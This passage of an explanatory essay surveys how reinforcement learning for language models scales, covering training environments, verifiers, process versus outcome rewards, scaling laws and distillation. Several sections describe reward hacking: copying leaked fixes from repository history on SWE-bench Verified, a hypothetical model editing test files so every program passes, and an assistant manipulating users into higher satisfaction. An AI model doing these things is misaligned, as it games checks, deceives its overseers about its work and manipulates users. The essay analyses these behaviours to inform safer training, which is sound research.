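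Once its programmers had supplied the rules of chess, AlphaZero could have kept learning for a year without their help, because its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did. A language model in hand-built environments would learn for a while, but eventually it would solve some tasks every time and the rest never. More computation would then help little until engineers added new tasks. A model that learns from a fixed stock of synthetic text has a similar problem once it has learned what it can from the text.

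Javed's test is good at detecting work that people have to keep doing, which is what matters for scalability, but it misses knowledge that people supply only once. For example, AlphaZero relied on human knowledge of the rules of chess, but the same few rules were enough for millions of games.

### Partial verifiers and reward hacking

The rules of a game also provide a complete verifier, which a program can satisfy only by winning. Most other tasks have only partial verifiers. For example, a researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests even though some are better designed. An outcome reward based on those tests gives them all the same score.

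*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate software through its visual interface, sets two minimum conditions for a verifier R:

R(starting state) = 0 and R(reference finished state) = 1

A bad verifier can easily meet these conditions. Suppose the task is to delete the oldest message in an inbox, and the verifier rewards any result that leaves one fewer message than before. It rejects the starting state and accepts the correct result, but it also rewards an agent that deletes the newest message. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a separate stage that tests whether each verifier matches the instruction and repairs it if not.

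A sound verifier is not enough if the model can find the answer in its environment. Barber and Denain point to a case on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. The code repository's history included changes that programmers had made after the point where the model was supposed to start. The model looked at these changes, where it could find the programmers' own fix. A model that copied this fix would pass all the tests without working out what was wrong.

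This happened on a benchmark, but the same loophole would be worse in training. If one of 16 attempts at a hard problem succeeded by copying the fix and the others failed without copying it, training would strongly reinforce looking for leaked answers. Engineers can delete the later history, but only after somebody has noticed the problem. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

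### Models that build environments

The best answer to Patel's objection is that models can increasingly do this work themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought in a 2025 post for the organisation that AI systems would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own. By August 2026 he had changed his view considerably, and told Patel in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* that companies use "huge amounts of AI labor" to build them. He thinks this labour, and a better understanding of which environments to build, have mattered much more than hiring additional experts.

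Models can produce environments cheaply. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) turns a request such as "generate 10 email management tasks, medium difficulty" into instructions, a simulated service and a verifier. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make 1,040 environments for $80, or less than 8 cents each, whereas a person needs hours to make one. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), models also write the tasks and the programs that check them.

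Many such environments are faulty, however. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of tasks in unchecked model-made web environments could be carried out. Removing faulty environments improved training even when the only reward came at the end. *AutoGym* (2026) adds that tasks written by a model in one pass often look harder than they are because their wording is convoluted. Its method starts from a blueprint instead, and some of the resulting tasks remain difficult for leading models.

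The closest equivalent to AlphaZero's self-play is *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025). It uses reinforcement learning to train one model both to plant bugs in working software and to repair them. Throughout training, the model scored higher on two benchmarks than a version trained on human data. It also did better than a model that only repaired bugs left over from earlier rounds, so it helped to keep creating new bugs as the model improved. But when the researchers used a simple prompt, the planted bugs became superficial one-line changes, so they had to design better ways of planting bugs.

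Such a system could keep training for some time without human intervention, but only on software that people had written. *SWE-growth* (2026), a more recent system, also relies on problems that developers have already solved. Its bug-planting model first learns from these problems, including their tests and repairs. In each round, it then makes new bugs based on the tasks that the model in training has just failed, which automates the difficulty schedule.

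Greenblatt guesses that leading companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on computation as on data, and infers that computation has driven more of the progress. Patel agrees that most of the money goes on computation, but thinks this is partly because computation is easier to scale up. He compares data to oil, which is only about 1.5% of GDP but is essential to the economy. He also cites the price of Mechanize, in which he is an investor, according to 鞭牛士's *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026). The oil comparison is a good reason to doubt that models would progress with no expert data at all, but Greenblatt claims only that they would not be much worse without the last two doublings of it.

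They disagree more sharply about work such as running a company or getting a bill through Congress, which has no equivalent of GitHub's ready-made tests. Patel doubts that models can become very good at such work without data from it. Greenblatt expects models to learn the general skill of adapting quickly by training in many environments where they have to work out the situation as they go, and then to use that skill in jobs for which nobody has built an environment.

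## Can process supervision scale with computation?

Process supervision can scale with computation if machines produce the step scores, and since 2023 researchers have found several ways to automate this scoring. However, most of these methods calculate a step's score from final results, so they are more efficient ways of training on outcomes. Scores based on a supervisor's approval have a different aim, but they improve only if the supervisor improves.

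### Steps labelled by people

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a model with 70 billion parameters. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers picked one by taking the most common answer or using a reward model to score the solutions.

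| Training | Way of picking a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human worked solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human worked solutions | reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human worked solutions | reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

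Both kinds of training produced about the same number of right answers, but outcome training left far more faulty reasoning behind those answers. The two reward models did about equally well, and the small gap between them means little because the raters often disagreed. The 3.5% in the last row would be 0.5% if a step counted as wrong only when both raters marked it wrong, and 6.5% if one rater were enough.

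The reward model trained on final answers had evidently learned to judge steps. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

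In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels on MATH, a dataset of much harder problems. Their reward model, trained on human step labels, picked a correct solution for 78% of a representative set of test problems, significantly more than one trained on outcomes. They used it only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy. Longer solutions may explain why the two studies differ, since a single label at the end gives less information about eight steps than about three.

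Human labels are expensive to scale. Uesato and colleagues trained their step model on 9,856 labels, and Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000. If each of those 800,000 took a minute, labelling them would take more than 13,000 hours, or six to seven years of full-time work for one person. Harder problems need more skilled labellers, and longer solutions have more steps to read. The labels also go out of date. As the policy changes during training, it produces new kinds of solutions with new kinds of mistakes, and a reward model trained on the old ones scores them less reliably.

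### Step scores from completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) replaces human labellers with computation. A second model, the completer, writes eight completions from each step, and the step's score is the share of them that reach the correct answer.

In the algebra example, suppose 6 of 8 completions succeed from the end of step 4 and 1 of 8 from the end of the faulty step 5. Step 4 then scores 0.75 and step 5 scores 0.125. One completion might still succeed after the error because the completer notices the mistake or makes a second one that cancels it.

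Wang and colleagues also describe a cruder label, which passes a step if any completion succeeds. They trained their reward model on this label because it fitted standard language-model software, but it would pass the faulty step 5. If the completer recovers from a bad step 4% of the time, the chance that at least one completion succeeds is 28% with eight completions and 93% with 64. More computation would therefore make this label worse, even though it makes the measured share of successful completions more accurate.

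Even a perfectly measured success rate depends on the completer. If the completer can finish the problem from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight completions will fail in 43% of cases. The step then looks worthless, although a better completer would show that it was sound.

The method produced labels for about 440,000 solutions, nearly six times as many as Lightman and colleagues' workers labelled. Wang and colleagues then used their step scores as rewards to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when a reward model scored only whole solutions. On GSM8K, it rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8%. Step scores gave the larger gains, but outcome rewards alone achieved most of the improvement on both tests.

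*AutoPSV* (2024) describes how to avoid the completions. A model learns from final answers to predict, after each step, the chance that the solution will succeed. It then flags a step as an error if the prediction falls by more than a set proportion. A drop from 0.75 to 0.125 is 83%, so the method would flag step 5 under any reasonable threshold.

### Rewarding progress towards the answer

A success rate of 0.75 after step 4 doesn't show whether step 4 achieved anything, because the rate may have been just as high before it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reward for a step should be the change in the success rate. The table shows the difference for the algebra solution, using assumed numbers of successful completions.

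| Point in the solution | Successful completions | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | – |
| After step 1 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| After step 4 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After step 5 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| After step 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.125 |
| After step 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
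| After step 8 | wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

The changes add up to −0.625, which is the final result of 0 minus the starting rate of 0.625. For any correct solution to the same problem, they add up to 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. A correct solution therefore scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one, as it does with a plain outcome reward.

This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. A potential function Φ gives every situation a number, and a step earns the difference between the numbers before and after it. Without discounting of later rewards, the total over *T* steps is:

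[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel. If every finished attempt has the same potential, adding these rewards to an outcome reward changes every attempt's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This holds for any potential function, so the result doesn't help in choosing one, and a bad choice can make the best policy take much longer to find.

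Rewarding the success rates themselves does not provide this protection. The wrong solution in the table would earn 2.875. If the model restated step 4 six times before making its mistake, it would earn another 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, for a total of 7.375. A correct solution with rates of 0.625, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.75, then 1 for each of the last four steps, would earn only 6.75. If the reward is instead the change in the success rate, restating a step earns nothing.

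Jia and colleagues prove both points more generally. They construct a task in which the policy that maximises rewards based on success rates falls short of the best possible policy by at least a third of the maximum outcome reward. They also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward. The advantage of a step is how much it improves the expected result over what that policy would achieve on average from the same point. In the algebra example, it is the change in the success rate.

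The second proof allows for errors. Let ε be the mean squared error of the estimated advantages, and let *e* be how far training falls short of the best policy for those estimates. The loss in expected outcome reward is then at most:

2H√(Cε) + e

H is the number of steps, and C measures how well the data cover the situations a policy could reach. The theorem does not show how to estimate advantages accurately with little computation, which policy's advantages to use, or whether training on them is faster than training on outcomes.

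Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover, instead of the model being trained. They do this because rewarding a model with its own advantages gives the same average update as outcome-only training, apart from its size. Outcome training already makes a step more probable, on average, to the extent that the step raises the model's chance of success.

The prover should be neither too strong nor too weak. If it can solve the problem from anywhere, it will succeed equally often before and after a useless or even harmful step, and if it always fails, it gives no information either. A prover somewhat weaker than the model in training can work well. Setlur and colleagues also credit each step only with its own change in the prover's success rate, because adding the changes from later steps would make most of the terms cancel again. This gives training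 new information, but the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

The experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters. Compared with a reward model that scored only final results, the step rewards made reinforcement learning five to six times more sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Training with them also produced solutions to hard problems that the original model could not solve even with a very large number of attempts. Earlier automatic step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%, so the choice of what to measure mattered considerably.

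### PRIME and step rewards without completions

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) reports that methods that estimate step scores from completions need about ten times as many rollouts as outcome training. The paper's method, PRIME, needs no extra rollouts. It trains a reward model on final answers and uses a mathematical identity to divide the model's score among the tokens.

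The reward model is itself a language model. It starts as a copy of the policy, and another copy stays fixed as a reference. The score of token *yₜ* is:

r(yₜ) = β log [ π_φ(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here π_φ is the probability under the reward model, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the scale. A solution's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the token scores add up to a score for the whole solution. Training adjusts the reward model so that this score, converted into a probability, predicts whether the answer is right.

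Suppose β is 1 and the reward model gives the faulty line at step 5 a tenth of the probability that the reference model does. If both models give every other step the same probability, step 5 scores log 0.1 = −2.3 and the other steps score zero. The total is then −2.3, which corresponds to a 9% chance that the solution is right. Nobody has labelled step 5, but if similar lines keep appearing in failed solutions, making them less probable improves the reward model's predictions.

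PRIME then adds these scores to the outcome reward and trains the policy on both. After every batch of solutions, it also updates the reward model with the new outcomes. Cui and colleagues found these updates essential. A reward model trained in advance and then left unchanged started out highly accurate but gradually became less so as the policy changed, while one that kept learning became more accurate. Starting the reward model as a plain copy of the policy also worked better than starting with one trained on 500,000 additional examples.

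In experiments on mathematics and code with a 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome-only learning in 40% of the steps. Each step took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), but PRIME still needed only about half the time overall. Its final training reward was 6.9% higher. It was still ahead by 3.7% when Cui and colleagues extended training to 800 steps, and by about 4.4% when they raised the number of solutions per problem from 4 to 16.

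These results suggest that PRIME scales with computation, at least where a program can check the answers. They do not show that it has a higher performance limit than outcome-only learning, because 800 training steps is far fewer than the 10,400 DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced the reward model behind PRIME, suggests that step labels may add little to such a method, since also training on step-level data brought no further improvement. Adding more solutions to the same problems helped more than adding new problems. This favours computation, because a model can write more solutions but people usually have to supply the problems.

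Cui and colleagues cite "The Bitter Lesson" in their conclusion, where they argue that reinforcement learning will become more important as human data run out. Sutton's essay therefore has supporters both among people who develop step rewards and among those who think outcome rewards are enough.

### Whether final results contain enough information

Jia and colleagues prove that a learner who gets only one total reward for a long attempt does not generally need far more data than one who gets a score at every step. In their set-up, the learner has a fixed collection of *n* attempts, each recorded with only its total reward, and a set of candidate rules for scoring steps. It picks the rule whose step scores add up most closely to the recorded totals. It can then use this rule to fill in the missing step scores and run any algorithm that requires them.

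With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in the estimated value of a policy is no more than a constant times:

H^(3/2) × √( C log(|R| / δ) / n )

H is again the number of steps, and |R| is the number of candidate rules. C, the coverage coefficient, is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the policy that collected the data did so. Halving the error requires four times as many attempts. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many for the same error, if the other quantities stay the same. This growth is polynomial, whereas exponential growth would soon make outcome supervision impractical.

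The proof avoids an exponential penalty by comparing individual actions instead of whole attempts. Suppose a robot crosses 20 rooms, each with two doors to the next room. The data come from a policy that picks doors at random, and the new policy always picks the left one. The new policy is about a million (2²⁰) times as likely to take the left door in all 20 rooms. But it is only twice as likely to take the left door in any one room, so C is 2.

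The theorem is less helpful for language models because a language model's situation includes everything it has written so far, whereas the robot's situation in room 20 is the same however it got there. By the last step, the language model's coverage coefficient is as large as the ratio for the whole attempt, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge for models that write token by token. Process supervision has the same coverage problem, so the theorem still implies that it has no large advantage. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a reasonable amount of data is enough for either method.

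The theorem also assumes that the data already exist, whereas R1-Zero and PRIME produce new attempts as they learn. Jia and colleagues leave that case to future work. The theorem does not cover the computation needed to extract the information either. They suggest that any advantage of step rewards in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms, which fits PRIME's faster learning from the same final answers.

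A more important limit for this dispute is that the theorem's step rewards add up to the outcome reward by definition, while a supervisor's approval scores may not. If a supervisor objects to a profitable but dishonest step, no amount of data about profits will reveal the objection.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards, and what it did next

DeepSeek did not use step rewards in the large-scale training of R1. Cui and colleagues, who were working on PRIME at about the same time, report that DeepSeek had reached conclusions similar to their own about three obstacles:

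- It is hard to say what counts as a step, or as a correct one. A wrong step can even help, by ruling out a line of attack.
- The reward model has to keep learning along with the policy to prevent reward hacking, and collecting new step labels throughout training is impractical.
- Training a separate reward model adds cost, especially if it needs labels for every step.

These are good reasons not to use human labels or a fixed reward model, but they are weaker objections to automatic step rewards. A wrong step that rules out a dead end can get a positive score if it raises the success rate. PRIME addresses the other two obstacles by learning from the final answers that outcome training already collects.

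Reward hacking remains a serious problem for any learned scorer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the scorer rewards steps for looking plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Adding up the scores makes this worse, because one undeserved high score also raises the credit of every step before it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a remedy, PURE, which uses the lowest score instead of the sum. If a scorer gave 0.9 to steps 1 to 4 of the algebra solution, 0.1 to step 5 and 0.8 to the rest, each of the first five steps would get 0.1 and the later steps would get 0, so the model would gain nothing by padding the solution with plausible steps.

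A developer can also make step rewards depend on a correct result. Posterior GRPO, a method in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), gives a model that writes a program a bonus for good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. When the program fails, merely persuasive reasoning gets no bonus, but neither does good reasoning.

DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning in 2025, though it scored whole proofs instead of single steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) gives two reasons why rewarding final answers is not enough. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to check.

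One verifier is a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematicians scored an initial set of machine-written proofs, and during training the verifier earned a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs.

This meant that if the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier could earn full reward by also giving it 0 and inventing a fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented fault could reduce the whole reward to zero. The average quality score the meta-verifier gave the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

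The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A worthless proof rated as perfect earns 0, the same proof with an accurate description of its flaws earns 0.24, and a rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it submits a proof.

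As the proofs got better, the remaining faults became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling too. The verifier wrote many independent reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier checked the faults they reported. A proof got the lowest score in its reports if enough of the reports giving that score held up, and it got 1 if no reported fault held up. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

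In process supervision, computation improves the supervisor as well as the policy. If one report from the verifier has a 5% chance of catching a subtle fault, 64 independent reports have a 96% chance of catching it. But more reports won't help if the verifier has never learned to recognise that kind of fault.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 reports on each proof. Mathematicians, rather than the verifier, graded the final proofs. The results are strong evidence that a verifier trained to judge reasoning can guide a model to a very high level, though people still supplied the first scores and the standard of rigour.

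### Judges and checks outside mathematics

*PRO-Step* (2026) points out that most research on step rewards still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. It presents a method for systems that look up documents while answering a question. The method's judge has to check both that a step follows logically and that the retrieved passages support it. The judge explains its verdict before giving a score.

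*FaithMed* (2026) evaluates medical reasoning against written criteria, or rubrics, that follow the stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the result. Search steps must meet the criteria for acquiring evidence, and steps after the model has found something must meet those for appraising and applying it. The training algorithm then compares each step with alternatives the model produced in a similar situation with similar evidence.

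Rubrics need much less human work than labels, because a model judge can apply one set of criteria to millions of steps. But people still have to write criteria for each field, and the judge has to be good enough to apply them. If the judge gives higher scores to long or confident answers, training on those scores will teach the policy to write that way.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the judge with programmed checks. Each basic operation available to the system has a declared input type and output type, and a program checks every step against these types. If an operation should return a list of dates, the check rejects anything else. These checks take little computation and need no step labels. They are also harder to fool than a learned judge, but they can pass a step that returns the wrong dates in the right format.

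For agents that act over many steps, programmed checks and judges both have trouble scoring actions whose value is unclear at the time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that researchers in this area instead estimate an action's value from eventual outcomes. This approach becomes more tempting the harder an action is to judge in advance.

### Automatic step rewards and approved steps

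Automatic step rewards and approval-based process supervision differ when a bad step leads to a good result. Suppose a coding model has to repair a bug, and only 1 of 8 completions from its current position would pass the tests. The model then edits the test file so that every program passes. All 8 completions now pass, so an automatic reward for progress gives the edit 8/8 − 1/8 = +0.875.

A plain outcome reward would also reinforce the edit, but the model learns it faster from the step reward, which marks the edit as the decisive move. Better credit assignment helps a model learn whatever raises the outcome reward, including ways to cheat. A supervisor who reads the edit before the tests run can instead mark it down. A careless supervisor might approve it, but the later success adds nothing to the edit's credit if training credits each step only with its own score.

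Setlur and colleagues say their step rewards are a way to "indirectly maximize" the final result. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) still defines a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer. For the purposes of the argument about catastrophic risk, these methods therefore count as training on outcomes. If these step rewards beat plain outcome rewards, that is not evidence that developers can build equally capable systems without optimising for results.

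| Source of the step score | Depends on later results? | What limits scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, as in Uesato and colleagues | no | hours of skilled labour |
| Completions, as in Wang and colleagues and Setlur and colleagues | yes | computation and problems with checkable answers |
| PRIME, by Cui and colleagues | yes | problems with checkable answers |
| Model judge with a rubric, as in *FaithMed* | no, unless the judge learned from results | the judge's ability and the rubric |
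| Programmed checks, as in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | no | what a program can check |

A developer might train a model judge to predict which steps lead to success, or keep whichever judge produces the best benchmark scores. The judge would still score steps before the results were known, but its scores would reflect what had worked in the past. If editing test files had usually worked, the judge could learn to score it highly.

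Uesato and colleagues illustrate why the distinction matters for safety with an assistant that serves the same users repeatedly. If it is rewarded for their total satisfaction, it may gain by making them want things that are easier to provide. If users instead evaluate each action separately, an action may still influence them, but their later ratings don't affect that action's reward, so training gives the assistant no incentive to manipulate them. Developers could also penalise manipulation directly, but only the kinds they can detect.

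The published experiments provide little evidence of how much this protection helps, because nearly all of them are about mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely there than elsewhere, since bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, a model can do well on outcomes through bad behaviour, such as manipulating a user into reporting higher satisfaction. The separate experiments on approval-based supervision, including *MONA*, provide better evidence about this protection and how much it reduces capability.

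Approval can scale to some extent. *DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that a machine judge can improve with computation and take over work from experts. But a proof contains everything needed to judge it, while the merit of a business decision or an experiment depends partly on what happens next. A supervisor who judges such a step in advance has to predict its consequences, so improving the supervision requires more accurate predictions.

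Uesato and colleagues give chip design as an example. Engineers can measure a finished layout's power consumption and area, and a system can learn from those numbers even if nobody understands why the layout works. Approving each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Uesato and colleagues argue that process-based methods will have to improve human understanding to compete on such tasks, perhaps by giving supervisors AI assistants or having AI systems argue opposing sides in front of them.

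## Does imitation at scale count as a scalable method?

Imitation scales with computation as long as there are good examples to copy. Text prediction has improved steadily with computation for years, and copying a stronger model can train a weaker one with little computation. But people have written a limited amount of text, and the models worth copying have usually become good through reinforcement learning.

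### Text prediction and its scaling laws

Pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model, has a single objective, which is to minimise the cross-entropy penalty on each next token. The average penalty is the loss, and the exponential of the loss is the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4.

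Training a model to predict text is close to what Sutton recommends in his essay. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or arithmetic into the model, and one objective trains the model in both, because knowing either helps to predict some text.

The loss also falls predictably as computation grows. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that it falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of text and the computation. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

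L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even if both grew without limit, because text is never fully predictable. For DeepMind's model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.94. Ten times as much text would cut the last term to 0.086, and a hundred times as much would cut it to 0.045.

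Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that lower loss has gone along with better performance in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, even though these reductions in loss look tiny. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still uses loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

Text prediction needs more human writing as computation grows. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation by increasing model size and text at about the same rate. Since computation is proportional to the product of the two, 100 times as much computation requires about 10 times as much text. The amount of text therefore grows with about the square root of computation, which is slow enough to count as scalable. The text also cost developers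 little at first, because people had already written it for other reasons. Sutton and Rogers disagree about whether such text counts as built-in human knowledge, and the scaling laws don't settle that question.

### How much text is left

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for differences in quality and for several passes over the same text. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

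DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Epoch AI's central estimate of the text available is about nine times that. By the square-root rule, training on that much text would call for about 80 times as much computation. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, a fixed budget would buy that much computation in 11 years. Developers' budgets have been growing, so they will probably reach the limit sooner.

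Synthetic text also extends the stock, but it is harder to estimate by how much. Rewriting existing text helps somewhat. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that its Kimi K2 model answered about 29% of a set of factual questions correctly after training on ten rewordings of a set of texts once each, compared with about 24% after ten passes over the originals. The rewordings made the existing facts easier to learn without adding new ones.

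Imitation can scale further when a stronger model writes the examples. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter base model imitated machine-written solutions to 400,000 problems and reached 60% on AIME 2024. Each doubling of the examples had raised its score by about the same amount. If the trend held, reaching 70% would take about 2 million problems. The company, which provides a service for training models, calls this extrapolation optimistic.

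Training on unchecked model-written text can cause model collapse, in which the text becomes narrower over several generations. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's training documents covered a rare topic, and the model writes 1,000 documents at the same rate. There is a 37% chance that none of them covers the topic, and a successor trained only on those documents could not recover it. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data to reduce this risk. Synthetic text therefore extends the stock of training text furthest when something adds information to it, such as a better teacher or a program that checks the answers.

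### Distillation and errors that build up

DeepSeek's report on R1 gives an early comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code. That copy scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another copy, trained only to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, scored 72.6%. For a model of that size, imitating a much larger one clearly worked better than learning from its own attempts, but the comparison left out the computation used to train the larger model.

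This kind of distillation has the same weakness as imitation in the algebra example, because the student gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, and that every step before the error earns one point. Over 8 steps, it loses 0.35 points on average, or 4% of the total. Over 80 steps, it loses about 25 points, or 32%, so it loses about 70 times as many points on a task ten times as long.

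Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the standard bound on this loss and then improve it. Up to constants, the standard bound on how much reward an imitator loses compared with its expert is:

R × H × log|Π| / n

R is the most total reward an attempt can earn, H is the number of steps, n is the number of example attempts, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. If every step can earn a point, R equals H, and the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

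Foster and colleagues prove that an imitator trained with the logarithmic penalty, the one language models use, can do better. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the bound is:

R × log|Π| / n

The number of steps has dropped out because a longer example also contains more information. If a policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps, an 80-step example has about a 55% chance of exposing it, compared with about 8% for an 8-step example. With the same number of examples, the learner can therefore rule out policies with much lower error rates. If going from 8 steps to 80 lowers the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a mistake in an attempt stays at about 8%.

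The theorem assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. Under these conditions, querying the expert about the learner's mistakes has no general advantage. In practice it often helps, so some assumption must fail.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suggest that the expert is imperfect. In their model, a good expert makes a random choice with probability η at each step, and the learner wants to match what the expert would achieve without these slips. If the learner has only a fixed set of examples, the number it needs is at least proportional to:

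(1 − η)^−(H + 2)

If the expert slips at 1% of steps and an attempt takes 10,000 steps, this factor is more than 10⁴³, and fewer than one example in 10⁴³ has no slips. If the learner can instead ask the imperfect expert what it would do in situations the learner has reached, the number of attempts needed grows only with the square of the length, a factor of 10⁸.

These are worst cases, in which a single slip can ruin an attempt and the student has to learn the correct continuation from clean examples. R1's students learned a great deal from long, imperfect reasoning, presumably because much of it included recoveries from mistakes. But Sriraman and colleagues' experiments agree with their theorem. When they made a teacher's answers to school mathematics problems much more random, students that had learned from their own attempts clearly outperformed students that had copied the teacher's answers.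 With a clean teacher, the two did about equally well.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

On-policy distillation gives the student a teacher's feedback on its own work. It combines the student's own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, with a signal at every token, as in imitation. One round goes as follows:

1. The student writes a solution to a problem.
2. The teacher model processes that solution and computes the probability it would have given to each token, given the tokens before it. It doesn't write anything itself, so this takes a single pass.
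3. Each token gets a score equal to log π_T − log π_θ, where π_T is the teacher's probability for the token and π_θ is the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. The student then writes new solutions.

The average score is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's and becomes more negative as they differ more. Its negative is the reverse KL divergence.

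In the algebra example, we can treat each line as a single token. Suppose that at step 5 the student assigns a probability of 0.6 to the wrong line, 2 = 6x − 8, and the teacher assigns it 0.01. The line's score is log(0.01 / 0.6) = −4.1, so training strongly lowers its probability. If another attempt contains the correct line, to which the student assigns 0.2 and the teacher 0.9, that line scores +1.5. Steps 6 to 8 of the wrong solution follow from the wrong line, so the student and teacher assign them similar probabilities, and they score close to zero.

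Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real example. The student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as simple arithmetic and does not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer is wrong but gets almost no penalty, because it is predictable from the preceding text.

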